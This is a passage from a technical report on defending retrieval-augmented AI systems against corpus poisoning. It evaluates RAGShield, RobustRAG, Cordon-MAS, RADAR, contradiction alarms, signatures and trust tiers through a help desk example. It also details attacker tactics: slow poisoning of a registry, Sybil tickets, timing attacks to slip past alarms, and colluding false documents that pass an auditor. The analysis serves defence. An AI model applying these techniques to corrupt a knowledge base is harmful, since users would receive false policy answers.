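The extractor uses fixed text patterns instead of a language model. Some find dollar amounts and percentages, 120 handwritten ones identify the entity, and 16 identify the attribute. Tax forms often give a figure without naming its subject in the same sentence, as in "enter $12,000", so a second pass assigns such a sentence the entity of its nearest neighbour. An early version with 45 entity patterns and no second pass could identify the entity for 40.5 per cent of 2,205 claims, and the final version could do so for 99.8 per cent. Most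 of the gain came from adding patterns, and covering other subjects, such as returns policies or drug doses, would require writing new ones.

The program then looks the claim up in a registry of values from other documents and calculates the share of other sources that agree with it:

κ = sources that agree / all other sources with a value for this claim

If there are at least two other sources, the claim is *verified* if κ is above 0.8, *suspicious* if κ is 0, and *disputed* in between. If there is only one other source, a mismatch makes the claim suspicious and a match leaves it *unverified*.

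In Patil's example, an insider adds a document that puts the single filer's deduction at $15,500. Three sources in the registry give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, so κ is 0/3 = 0. RAGShield flags the claim and blocks the passage, and the model answers from a passage that says $15,000. RAGShield compares numbers, not embeddings, so the size of the change doesn't matter.

A second check uses a calendar. The IRS announces new tax figures in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. RAGShield therefore flags a document that changes a figure in June, even if most of the registry is already corrupt. An attacker can evade this check by waiting until November. In a test on 100 alterations, the calendar check alone caught 22, most of which used figures from an earlier year.

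### 430 alterations and none missed

Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications. The extractor found 199 distinct claims, and 86 of them appeared in at least two passages. Patil altered each of those 86 in five ways, by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000 or by cutting the figure by about 3 per cent, and RAGShield caught all 430 alterations.

The result is good, but the test left out the other 113 claims, which are the hardest cases because each appeared in only one passage and the registry had nothing to compare it with. The entity patterns were also based on claims that earlier versions had missed in this same corpus, so they would probably do worse on new documents.

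The false alarm rate is a bigger gap. Patil reports no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but the extractor found no claims in them, so there was nothing to flag. The unaltered IRS passages would have been a better test, because tax guides contain many worked examples and figures for earlier years, some of which would presumably conflict with the registry.

Patil also tested attackers who know how the extractor works and change how they write a figure. The extractor missed the value in 43 of 139 attempts (31 per cent). In the other 96, the comparison caught the alteration. Patil argues that a figure written in an unusual way is also harder for the language model to repeat, which is plausible, but Patil did not measure it.

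In a separate test, Patil corrupted the registry itself. With three sources per claim, RAGShield detected 83 per cent of alterations when none or one of the sources was false, 88 per cent when two were, and 46 per cent when all three were. Detection rose with two false sources only because the sources disagreed with one another, and Patil notes that the system may in that case be flagging the correct value.

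Slow poisoning corrupts a registry in just this way if the registry is built from the corpus. Suppose the help desk builds one from its 20 genuine passages about the deadline and keeps the documents it flags. The first 14-day notice matches none of the 20, so it is suspicious. Once *n* false notices are in, a new and genuine 30-day notice scores

κ = 20 / (20 + *n*)

and from the fifth false notice onwards this is no longer above 0.8. The registry then disputes the true notices along with the false ones. A false notice would need more than 80 false predecessors to be verified, so 42 never get that far. But RAGShield resolves a dispute by substituting a passage with the consensus value, and if all sources carry equal weight, that value becomes 14 days once the false notices outnumber the genuine ones. The operator can prevent this by keeping tickets out of the registry, or by giving the official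 policy more weight than any number of tickets.

### When two sources are independent

Agreement between sources supports a claim only if the sources could have disagreed. Patil calls two sources independent for a claim if they obtained the value through different publication channels, such as an agency's own publication and the official government gazette. The channels may all report the same original decision.

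This definition is loose, because if the gazette prints whatever the agency sends, an error at the agency appears in both. Under a stricter definition, two sources are independent if a mistake or an attack in one does not make the other more likely to be wrong. Three independent sources that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time are all wrong about once in 8,000 claims (0.05³), but if two sources copy the third, all three are wrong once in 20.

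The main IRS test didn't meet even the looser definition. It counted different passages as different sources, although one agency wrote all five publications and some passages came from the same publication. This matters a great deal when an attacker can add many passages, but hardly matters when the attacker alters only one.

Copying can create false agreement between documents without anyone intending it. Suppose a customer quotes a wrong deadline in a ticket, an agent forwards the ticket to a shared mailbox, and a summary of the mailbox ends up on the wiki. Three connectors then deliver three documents containing the same claim, all of which trace back to that customer.

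An attacker can deliberately make one source look like many by using false identities. In the help desk example, the attacker can open 42 tickets from 42 email addresses, and a program that counts documents or senders will treat them as 42 independent sources. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. To count independent sources, an operator has to group documents by where they came from, and the text alone does not contain that information.

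### One answer per passage

Another approach limits how much each retrieved passage can influence the answer, since some may be false. The best-known example is RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. A false passage can corrupt its own group's answer, but the model never reads it alongside the genuine passages, so it cannot cause the model to reject them.

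This design allows a *certificate*, which is a proof that the answer to a particular question will stay correct as long as no more than a given number of retrieved passages are corrupted, whatever those passages contain. The proof for a simple majority vote with one answer per passage is short. Suppose *v* passages would all give the correct answer. In the worst case, each false passage takes the place of a correct one, so *a* false passages leave *v* − *a* correct votes against *a* false ones. The correct answer wins if

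*v* − *a* > *a*, that is, *a* < *v*/2

With five passages that all state the deadline, the vote can withstand two false ones. (RobustRAG's own ways of combining answers are more elaborate, and so are its proofs.)

The limit applies to the passages retrieved for one question, not to the corpus, so every false document the attacker adds makes it more likely that the passages retrieved for some question will exceed it. The table again assumes 20 genuine passages about the deadline, one new false passage a day, and a search that picks five at random from all of them.

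| Day | False passages in the corpus | Questions for which at least three of the five are false |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 9% |
| 14 | 14 | 33% |
| 21 | 21 | 52% |
| 28 | 28 | 66% |
| 42 | 42 | 81% |

In the first week the vote helps a lot, because most questions about the deadline already retrieve a false passage but few retrieve three of them. At the end of the attack the certificate is still valid, but its condition no longer holds for most questions, and the system does not alert the operator to this.

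Experiments show the same weakness with fewer false passages. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, placed planted instructions in the highest-ranked of ten retrieved documents, and RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 7 per cent of questions. When they used the top two documents, the figure was 28 per cent. Two out of ten is well short of a majority, but retrieved documents that don't answer the question cast no vote for the correct answer. (Chen and colleagues report the test with several positions only for planted instructions and not for false statements.)

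Patil raises the related objection that, in a mixed corpus, an altered passage is often the only one retrieved about the figure it gives, so there is no majority of other passages to contradict it. The help desk has 20 passages about refund deadlines, so it is better protected there than on most of its customers' questions.

### Auditing claims before the model writes

Yu and colleagues tested a simpler approach on scientific claims and Natural Questions, giving the model all the passages and telling it to watch for contradictions. This instruction reduced the share of questions for which the model endorsed the attacker's claim from 34 to 24 per cent. In those remaining cases, the model endorsed the claim although it had noted contradictions while reasoning.

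Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports that models' internal states contain information about dangerous contradictions, but their answers do not use it. It also criticises earlier studies of conflicting evidence for presenting all the documents at once. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares several RAG designs under poisoning and finds that all of them rarely both give the correct answer and mention the conflict. These low rates are probably overestimates, because the model that scored the replies was right only about half the time when it judged that a reply had spotted a contradiction.

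Yu and colleagues conclude that the model that writes the answer should never read the retrieved text. In their system, Cordon-MAS, an Extractor turns the text into claims, each with an entity, a relation and an object. An Auditor scores each claim without access to the documents. A Gate checks whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question, and a Synthesizer writes the answer from those claims only.

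The Auditor's score combines two quantities. *S* is the share of claims about the same entity, from other documents, that agree with this one. *I* is how much the answer would change without it. The risk is

*R* = *I* × (1 − *S*)

The system rejects a claim if *R* is above 0.65 and certifies it if *R* is 0.45 or less. A lone false notice that would change the answer completely has *I* = 1 and *S* = 0, so *R* is 1 and the system rejects it.

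The same formula can work in the attacker's favour. Suppose the search returns three false notices and two genuine ones, and every claim has an influence of 0.9. Two of the other four documents support each false claim, so *R* = 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, and the system certifies it. Only one of the other four supports each true claim, so *R* = 0.9 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.68, and the system rejects it. By the fourth week, the help desk's search returns about three false passages out of five on average.

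In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used up to 50 questions from each of five sets. Cordon-MAS endorsed the attacker's claim for 2.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 27.5 per cent for an undefended system and 14.3 per cent for RobustRAG. The drop from 27.5 to 2.1 is a relative reduction of 92.4 per cent, the figure in the paper's abstract.

That figure did not hold up well in Yu and colleagues' further tests on SciFact, the set of scientific claims. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each system endorsed the false claim.

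| Test on SciFact | Questions | No defence | Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 50 | 62 | 2 |
| New sample of questions | 98 | 65 | 47 |
| Same sample, with a plausibility check added | 98 | 65 | 27 |
| CorruptRAG, five false documents per question, with the plausibility check | 50 | 62 | 26 |

In the new sample, the search happened to return more false documents that agreed with one another. Yu and colleagues call the larger sample more reliable for SciFact but use the smaller one for their headline result because they tested the competing defences on it. The repeat on Natural Questions went better, with 4 per cent for Cordon-MAS and 8 per cent without a defence.

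In the plausibility check, the Auditor compares each claim with what the model learned in training. This helps with published science but would help little with claims about a company's returns period.

Yu and colleagues also designed attacks against the Auditor. When several false documents supported one another, their claims passed the audit 70 per cent of the time and got through the whole pipeline 63 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues accept that no comparison within a corpus can distinguish collusion from genuine agreement once the attacker controls all the retrieved sources, and they recommend using outside evidence such as a source's authority or a signature. In a separate table, they report an attack success rate of only 8 to 10 per cent under collusion, but they calculated those figures by scaling other results rather than measuring them.

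The audit also removed less of the poison than the headline result suggests. For an average question set, the search returned 151 false documents, and the Extractor took claims from only 42 of them. The Auditor then rejected 86 per cent of those. Most of the false documents were therefore dropped before the audit, partly by design and partly, Yu and colleagues suspect, because extraction failed. A better Extractor might let more of them through.

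Cordon-MAS also left 40 per cent of questions unanswered when there was no attack. It answered about 49 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 53 per cent for the undefended system, which answered every question. That may be acceptable for a tax office, but a help desk would probably soon drop a system that left so many questions unanswered.

### A system that remembers its last answer

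All of these checks start afresh with each question. RADAR, which Chen and colleagues designed for systems that search the web, also uses its previous answer. The model writes a short answer from each retrieved document separately, and a second model scores how strongly each pair of answers agrees or conflicts. An algorithm then divides the documents into reliable and unreliable ones. It picks the division with the lowest total penalty for separating documents whose answers agree and for classing documents as reliable when their answers conflict with the rest. It treats the previous answer as another document.

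How strongly RADAR holds on to the old answer depends on two numbers. The prior π is the average agreement between the old answer and the documents that the search returned last time. *L* is its average agreement with the new documents. The updated belief is

*b* = π*L* / (π*L* + (1 − π)(1 − *L*))

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions whose answers change from year to year, with 50 web pages for each question and year. When the highest-ranked page was false, RADAR gave the attacker's answer to 17.5 per cent of questions, compared with 53 per cent for an undefended system and 34 per cent for RobustRAG. They do not report a test in which false documents build up gradually, so experiments have yet to show how RADAR would handle slow poisoning.

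The formula suggests that it would. Suppose the old answer is "30 days" and every passage either agrees with it or contradicts it.

- In a sudden attack, 95 per cent of passages agreed last time and 40 per cent agree now. The belief in "30 days" is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03) ≈ 0.93, so the old answer has strong support.
- In a gradual attack, 45 per cent agreed last time and 40 per cent agree now. The belief is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.33) ≈ 0.35.

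The passages retrieved today are the same in both cases. The gradual attack does better because it has already worn down the prior. Even the sudden attack is held off for only one step, because RADAR recalculates the prior each time from the latest documents. At the next step π is 0.40, and if 40 per cent of passages still agree, the belief falls to about 0.31. Once the answer has become "14 days", the memory starts to protect that instead. (The final division also depends on how the documents agree with one another, so these numbers show only the pull of the memory.)

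A system that used a longer history, or kept its prior from a period known to be clean, would be harder to poison gradually but slower to accept real changes. Patil lists the same problem as future work and proposes regularly re-checking the whole registry against official publications to catch values that an attacker shifts a little with each update.

### Adding up contradictions

Gradual change does show up in the number of contradictions. Suppose a checker compares each new help desk document with the official policy and finds that an average of two a day contradict the refund deadline, because customers misremember it and agents mistype it. If an attacker raises that average to three, neither a single contradiction nor a day with three of them is unusual.

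Cumulative-sum detection keeps a running score of the excess:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *c*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of contradictions on day *t*, *m* is the normal daily average, and *c* is an allowance that stops small random excesses from adding up. The score cannot fall below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches *h*. With *m* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, daily counts of 2, 4, 3, 1 and 5 give scores of 0, 1.5, 2, 0.5 and 3.

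During the attack, the score rises by an average of 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day. If *h* is 8, it takes about 8 / 0.5 = 16 days to reach the alarm. The true average is slightly shorter, about 14 days if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, because the score can't fall below zero on quiet days. An alarm that instead checks each day separately and goes off at seven or more contradictions would take an average of 30 days, because 3.35 per cent of days during the attack reach seven.

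| Alarm | Average wait once the attack begins | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more contradictions in one day | 30 days | 220 days |
| Cumulative sum with *c* = 0.5 and *h* = 8 | 14 to 16 days | about 260 days |

So the cumulative sum detects the attack in about half the time, with slightly fewer false alarms. It also does better than counting all refund documents would, because the attacker's one document a day stands out more against two contradictions than against five documents.

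An alarm after two weeks is still late, because by then nearly every question about the deadline retrieves a false notice. But it will usually come before the false notices outnumber the 20 genuine ones, when a majority vote still works for most questions and the operator has only two weeks of documents to search.

An attacker who knows about the alarm can slow down. At one false document every two days, the average excess equals the allowance, so the score has no upward trend and reaches *h* only by chance, after about 39 days on average. Only about 20 false notices would be in place by then, which limits the attacker's gain. A smaller *c* would detect slower attacks but raise more false alarms.

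False alarms also increase in proportion to the number of subjects. An operator who watches 200 subjects would get about five a week. Doubling *h* to 16 would cut that to roughly one every six weeks, but the average time to detect a real attack would grow to about 30 days.

The calculation holds only if the checker finds contradictions reliably and the attacker cannot influence the reference or the normal average. If the operator recalculated *m* every month from recent counts, boiling-frog poisoning would work here too.

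### When the policy really changes

If the company extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, the first notice of the new rule would contradict all 20 passages about the deadline. RAGShield's registry would classify that notice as suspicious, just as it would the attacker's first notice. Every check that relies on agreement has this problem, because true and false changes both first appear in a minority of passages.

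After a real change, a majority check can keep returning the old answer. The help desk has 20 passages about the deadline and its tickets expire after 90 days, so about one passage is replaced every four and a half days. If every replacement states the new rule, it takes about 45 days for them to reach half, and until then a vote would tend to give customers the wrong deadline. The attacker adds one document a day and needs only 21 days to get a majority. A rule that waits for enough agreement would therefore accept the attack sooner than a real change.

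Chen and colleagues describe a case of this in RADAR. For a question about a sports title, the search found only one useful document about the new winner. A false document outweighed it, RADAR filtered out the correct evidence, and the memory kept the previous year's answer.

The contradiction alarm has a similar weakness. If the company forgets to update its reference, every correct notice about the 60-day rule counts as a contradiction and raises the score. Staff who find that the last three alarms were policy changes will probably assume that the fourth is one too.

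Patil's calendar works around this for tax figures, because the government changes them on a schedule. A company has no fixed schedule for changing its returns policy, but it could keep its own list of approved changes and their effective dates, and update the reference on those dates. The system could then accept a new deadline on the list before most documents agree with it, and treat any other new deadline as suspicious however many documents repeat it. The text of a notice can't replace such a list, because anyone can write that the policy has changed, including people with no authority to change it.

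## What a record of origin can and cannot prove

A list of approved policy changes is useful only if the help desk can tell who wrote it. A digital signature can show which key signed a text and whether anyone has changed it since. Several standards use signatures to record where a document came from and what happened to it on the way.

### From a text to a signature

To sign documents, Ana needs two linked numbers: a *private key* that only she has, and a *public key* that the help desk uses to check her signatures. There are four steps:

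1. Ana's software puts the notice into a *canonical form*, a fixed way of writing the same content, so that differences such as the order of the fields don't matter.
2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the result.
3. It combines the hash with her private key to produce the signature.
4. The help desk's software repeats steps 1 and 2 on the notice it received, then uses the public key to check that the signature fits the hash.

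W3C's *Data Integrity EdDSA Cryptosuites v1.0* (2023), a draft web standard, follows this sequence using Ed25519, a signature algorithm that NIST accepts for US government use.

An older method called RSA shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose Ana's private key is 7, her public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of her notice is 4. Her software raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

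4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. The help desk raises it to the 3rd power and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The result matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody changes "30" to "14" in the notice and its hash becomes 5, the match fails. (Anyone could work out a private key this small. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.)

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact text. The help desk still needs a registry or certificate to link the public key to Ana, and anyone who can edit that registry can pass off their own key as hers.

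### What an attestation adds

An *attestation* is a signed, machine-readable statement about a file, usually about how it was made. *Software attestations*, from the software supply-chain security framework SLSA, separates the signature from the statement and requires the statement to identify the file it describes. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* gives the statement a *subject* (the file, identified by its hash), a *predicate type* (the kind of information) and a *predicate* (the information itself).

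An attestation for the refund notice might record that version 4.2 of the help desk's converter turned a PDF into text, along with the hashes of both. If that version later turned out to rearrange text, as Ask Astro's code did with GitHub discussions, the operator could use these records to find every document it had converted.

In-toto matches subjects by hash alone, regardless of file name. A statement can list hashes from several algorithms, and a single match is enough, so the statement's producer and consumer have to agree on which algorithms to accept. Otherwise, a match under a broken algorithm would count.

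### Four standards and the connectors they suit

| Standard | What it records | Who signs | Where the help desk could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM | A domain's mail server sent this body and these headers | The sending domain | Shared mailbox, emailed tickets |
| C2PA content credentials | Origin, edits and any use of AI | Whoever holds the signing certificate, often a software maker or publisher | Images and documents from websites or drives |
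| in-toto attestations | A step that produced a file | The person or program that carried out the step | Its own conversion, splitting and embedding |
| W3C PROV | Which item came from which, through what activity, and who was responsible | Nobody, unless the operator adds signatures | Wiki histories, summaries |

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) identifies a domain rather than a person, so an attacker who opens accounts with a large mail provider can send 42 false tickets that all carry valid signatures. When a support agent forwards a customer's message as a new email, the company's own server signs it, so the customer's words arrive with the company's signature. Domains also replace their keys from time to time, so the connector has to check the signature on arrival and save the result.

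C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called a *manifest*, to a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that manifests are optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. The help desk would therefore lose nearly all its files if it required manifests, but without that requirement an attacker can leave the manifest off.

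C2PA began with pictures and video, and in February C2PA (2026) announced that version 2.3 also covers plain text. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 allows a manifest in a web page's code, in a comment block, or in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Invisible characters may interfere with other defences. An early version of RAGShield, which Patil has since rewritten, strips hidden characters and blocks a document if they make up more than 20 per cent of it. If it counted the manifest as hidden text, it might block a short notice because of the notice's own credentials. Publishers can avoid this problem by storing manifests separately, which C2PA also allows.

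A valid manifest can accompany a false document. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, validation checks only whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and have not been tampered with. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. Even the recorded history may be unreliable. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks that replace a manifest with one containing altered assertions.

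### A provenance record for the help desk

None of these standards covers the whole route from a customer's email to a stored passage, so the help desk needs its own record. The table compares the entries for a genuine notice and a false ticket.

| Field | Genuine notice | False ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Source and item | Policy drive, returns notice | Ticket system, one ticket |
| Version | 3 | 1 |
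| Hashes of the original and of the extracted text | Both stored | Both stored |
| Author's name as given | Ana | A customer's name |
| How the author was verified | Ana's signature | Control of an email address |
| Subjects on which the author may state policy | Refunds | None |
| Time given by the source, and time of arrival | Both stored | Both stored |
| Documents it quotes or summarises | None | None declared |
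| Connector, software versions and ingestion batch | Stored | Stored |

The record needs separate fields for the name and its verification because a connector can copy a made-up name. It also needs separate fields for the two times because the source controls its own clock, so a thief with Ana's key could backdate a notice to before the theft.

Patil's early version uses a shorter record with the text's hash, the source, a trust rating, the key, a time and a signature. The signature covers only the hash, source and time, so anyone who can edit the stored record could raise the trust rating without invalidating the signature. The operator should therefore look up the rating by source each time. Patil estimates that the record adds about 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, which would come to 12 seconds and less than a megabyte a day at the help desk.

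Ana's signature does not cover what the connector stores, because she signed the PDF and the connector stores text extracted from it. The help desk has to keep the PDF or have the converter attest that the text came from it.

Splitting a document has the same effect. The 700-token notice becomes three passages, and none of them has the hash that Ana signed. Each passage therefore needs the document's identifier and version, and the passage's position in the document. The intake software could sign each passage separately, but that signature would be direct evidence that the passage came from the software and only indirect evidence that it came from Ana.

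A summary can combine text from several origins. In Patil's design, a passage inherits the trust rating of its document, an embedding inherits the rating of its passage, and a combined text takes the rating of its least trusted part. This prevents a false ticket from gaining trust when software summarises it along with official pages. However, the rule may be too strict for a corpus that is mostly tickets. If half the passages on a subject come from tickets, about 97 per cent of random selections of five include at least one of them (1 − 0.5⁵), so nearly every answer gets the lowest rating.

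These rules work only when software does the copying. If a support agent reads a false ticket and types "returns within 14 days" into the company wiki, the connector records the agent as the author and the wiki as the source. The record is accurate, but it doesn't show that the claim came from a customer. Asking staff to link to their source when they write about policy would help, but only when they do so.

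### Signed embeddings

*VectorSmuggle* proposes VectorPin, a scheme that signs each embedding as soon as the model produces it. The signature covers the embedding model's name, the time, and hashes of the embedding and the passage's text. The paper is mainly about insiders who hide stolen data inside embeddings. It proposes signatures because statistical detectors did no better than chance against one hiding method on more than 26,000 passages.

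The scheme also helps against poisoning, because an outsider who writes straight to an exposed database has no valid key. The table gives the result of a full check, which compares the stored text and embedding with the signed hashes.

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered the stored embedding | Embedding does not match |
| Somebody altered the stored text | Text does not match |
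| An outsider signed a false passage with another key | Unknown key or invalid signature |
| Somebody falsified the document before the model embedded it | Valid |
| A thief used the real signing key | Valid |

These results follow from the design, and the paper supports them with unit tests rather than attacks on a working RAG system. It reports no built-in check of this kind in seven widely used vector stores, so operators would have to add one themselves.

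Several details matter more for poisoning than for smuggled data:

- The protocol allows a quicker check of the signature alone. An attacker could copy a genuine signature onto a false passage and pass this check, so the help desk needs the full one before the model reads the passage.
- *VectorSmuggle* treats altered text as less urgent than an altered embedding, and suggests that signing the passage again may be enough. That is risky for a help desk. The language model reads the text, so re-signing an altered refund notice would give a false passage a valid signature.
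- A genuine signature stays valid if somebody copies its whole passage into another collection, for example from an archive of old policies into the current corpus. Operators can prevent this by including the collection and record identifiers in the signed data.
- Signatures on individual passages don't reveal a missing passage. Somebody who deletes the genuine 30-day notices leaves every remaining signature intact, unless the operator also keeps a signed list of what the corpus should contain.

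### The insider argument

The 42 false tickets would all get valid VectorPin signatures, because they were false before the help desk embedded them. Signing at the source, by the author, might seem to solve this. The standard objection concerns insiders:

1. Checking a signature establishes only that the holder of a valid key signed this text.
2. An insider holds a valid key.
3. The insider can therefore sign a false document that passes the check.
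4. So a system that admits every document with a valid signature has no protection against insiders.

Patil tested this with 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 false documents. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each attack succeeded.

| Attacker | No defence | Signature check only |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 8.0 | 0 |
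| Insider with a valid key | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Insider who adapted to the defence | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The insider rows support the argument, but the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise, because the program rejected documents without a valid signature and admitted the rest. It also simulated the signatures with a shared secret instead of using Ed25519, so the zeros are not evidence of how well a real signing system would resist attacks.

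Patil also offers a theorem that if a share *p* of the corpus has valid attestations, an outsider who cannot forge them succeeds at most (1 − *p*) times as often as without the defence. Suppose the 42 false passages entered before the help desk required signatures, and every other passage is now signed. The unsigned share is about 0.02 per cent, so by the theorem the attack's success rate would fall to at most about one five-thousandth of its undefended rate. But Zou and colleagues' experiments showed that success depends on whether the search returns the false passages, and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. A signature requirement therefore stops outsiders only if it covers every passage on the subject they target.

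The second premise of the insider argument is too broad, because not every insider needs a key that is valid for every subject. If only three people can sign refund rules, the rest of the staff are outsiders for refunds. The fourth step also assumes that one signature is enough. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) pairs insider attacks with separation of duties, approval workflows, audit logs and key management. If every refund notice needs signatures from two people, a dishonest employee can't publish a false one alone, but can still do so by colluding with another signer or persuading a busy one to sign without reading.

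An attacker may not need a signing key to get false content signed. If the ticket connector automatically signs everything it collects, a customer's false ticket gets a valid signature within minutes. An operator who then treats all signed content as trusted is trusting every customer as much as an insider.

Patil also tested an attack in which an insider changed one number in each of 20 documents already in the corpus. The full system, which also compared new documents with existing ones, missed these changes, and the attack succeeded on 17.5 per cent of the questions. Patil suggests storing each document's hash and requiring a new attestation for every change, but did not test either. Stored hashes would expose an edit that bypassed the signing system, but an insider who can sign the new version would still get the edit accepted.

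### What the signature still buys

Once investigators find one false notice, they can look up who signed it and find everything else with the same signature, instead of searching 84,000 documents for a similar claim.

How much this helps depends on how finely the operator divides the sources:

- If one customer account sent 50 tickets and 42 were false, removing them all costs 8 genuine tickets.
- If each false ticket came from a different account, looking up the account leads to one ticket and the other 41 remain.
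- If the only signature is the connector's, the set includes everything that connector collected, which could be most of six weeks' intake.

The record may also name the wrong person. If a thief signs documents with Ana's key, the record lists Ana as their source. It still identifies which documents to re-examine, but it doesn't prove that she wrote them.

Patil combines detection and investigation in one formula. If *D* is the chance of detecting a false document from its content and *F* is the chance of tracing it afterwards, the "effective defense" is

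*D* + (1 − *D*) × *F*

With *D* at 6 per cent and *F* at 90 per cent, this comes to about 91 per cent. But 94 per cent of the false documents would still have reached customers before anyone traced them, so an assessor should ask for *D* and *F* separately.

### Trust tiers

Once the help desk knows where a passage came from, it can treat sources differently. Patil's early system has five tiers, from 1.0 for laws and regulations and 0.8 for agency publications down to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material. It then ranks passages by

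similarity × τ^α

where τ is the tier's rating and α sets how much the rating counts. Suppose the company's returns page rates 0.8, tickets rate 0.3, and α is 1. In the earlier two-number example, the false passage narrowly beat the genuine one, by 0.97 to 0.96. Now the genuine one wins by 0.77 to 0.29.

The weighting can also push useful tickets out of the results. Any official passage with a similarity above about 0.36 would outrank even the closest ticket. A customer who asks about a fault that only other customers have described might get an answer based on five loosely related official passages.

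Patil varied α from 0 to 3, and the attack's success rate stayed at zero, even at α = 0, where the ratings have no effect. The test therefore provides no evidence that the weighting helped.

A minimum tier for sensitive questions seems more promising. Patil's design requires a tier of at least 0.6 for financial questions and 0.8 for legal and medical ones. If the help desk treated refunds as a financial subject, tickets could not influence those answers, however many the attacker sent. This works only if the software recognises refund questions and false claims do not reach a higher tier through forwarded mail or the wiki. Patil did not test this rule separately.

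### Reputation that a patient attacker can earn

Fixed tiers treat every customer alike, so an operator may prefer a score that rises as a source builds up a clean record. A simple formula is

score = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

where *g* is the number of documents from the source that caused no known problem and *b* is the number found to be false. A new account starts at 0.5.

An attacker who sends one harmless ticket a day reaches a score of 0.95 after 18 days. If the attacker then sends 42 false tickets and nobody notices, each one counts as clean and the score rises to 0.98. If somebody catches one of them, the score is still 0.97. The formula counts only the problems that somebody has found, so false tickets that get past the filter raise the attacker's score.

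Harsher penalties help only after a detection. An operator could instead count only documents checked against an outside reference, but checking takes work and most tickets contain nothing to check.

Reputation does make more work for the attacker if the operator also limits how much each account can contribute. With one false ticket per account, the attacker needs 42 accounts, and giving each a record of 18 harmless tickets takes 756 tickets. Those are a nuisance to submit, but they make up less than 1 per cent of six weeks' intake.

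A source's age is even weaker evidence, because an attacker can take over an old account or buy a lapsed domain, as Carlini and colleagues did. An earned score is probably safest when used only to rank sources within a tier, not to promote them to a higher one. For example, a customer who has sent honest tickets for ten years still has no authority to set the returns period.

### What official guidance asks for

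NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It asks operators to:

- use authoritative sources where possible and log the path that data takes through the system
- keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed
- check hashes during storage and transfer
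- sign original data, and have whoever makes a revision sign it
- verify data before ingestion and sign it on arrival.

The ledger could show that somebody had deleted a passage, which VectorPin cannot. Signed revisions suit a company's policy drive but not a public wiki, whose editors have no keys to sign with. The guidance also recommends content credentials but warns that they do not establish whether content is true.

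The document doesn't measure how much any of these recommendations reduces poisoning, and much of it concerns training data. For web-crawled data, NSA recommends relying on consensus, for example by accepting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. At the help desk, an attacker with 42 accounts could produce that kind of agreement. NSA also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly until some system for establishing trust exists.

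NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 on adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. Patil matches RAGShield to 15 controls in that catalogue, including change control and integrity checks. The matches are Patil's own, and NIST withdrew the main control, SA-12 on supply chains, in the cited edition and moved it into a new group. The list is therefore not proof of compliance. The 2025 edition of OWASP's risk list, the one before this August's, advised operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources and to audit the knowledge base regularly.

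In the joint guidance, NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be *data drift*, the ordinary change in a system's input over time, and that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This rule could mislead an operator facing slow poisoning. At the help desk, wrong answers about refunds would become more common over several weeks, and an operator who followed the rule would probably look for a change in customers' habits before suspecting an attacker.

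## Admission rules, quarantine and removal

Stopping the false tickets before the search can return them is easier than working out weeks later why the assistant's answers are wrong. The attacker targeting the help desk relies on a connector that accepts text from anyone, a corpus where the search can return a customer's ticket instead of the returns policy, and nobody counting or reading what arrives. Admission rules can change all three conditions, though every rule also has drawbacks for the company.

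### Who may add a document

The simplest rule is to refuse any source that nobody has approved. AWS similarly advises ingesting data only from trusted sources whenever possible. At the help desk, this rule would stop the campaign at the first ticket, but it would also exclude most genuine tickets, which come from customers. The company can avoid much of that loss by deciding separately whether to accept a ticket and whether to add it to the corpus. Support staff can then answer a stranger's ticket without a connector copying it. The assistant would lack only information that customers alone have, such as a workaround for a fault that the company hasn't documented yet.

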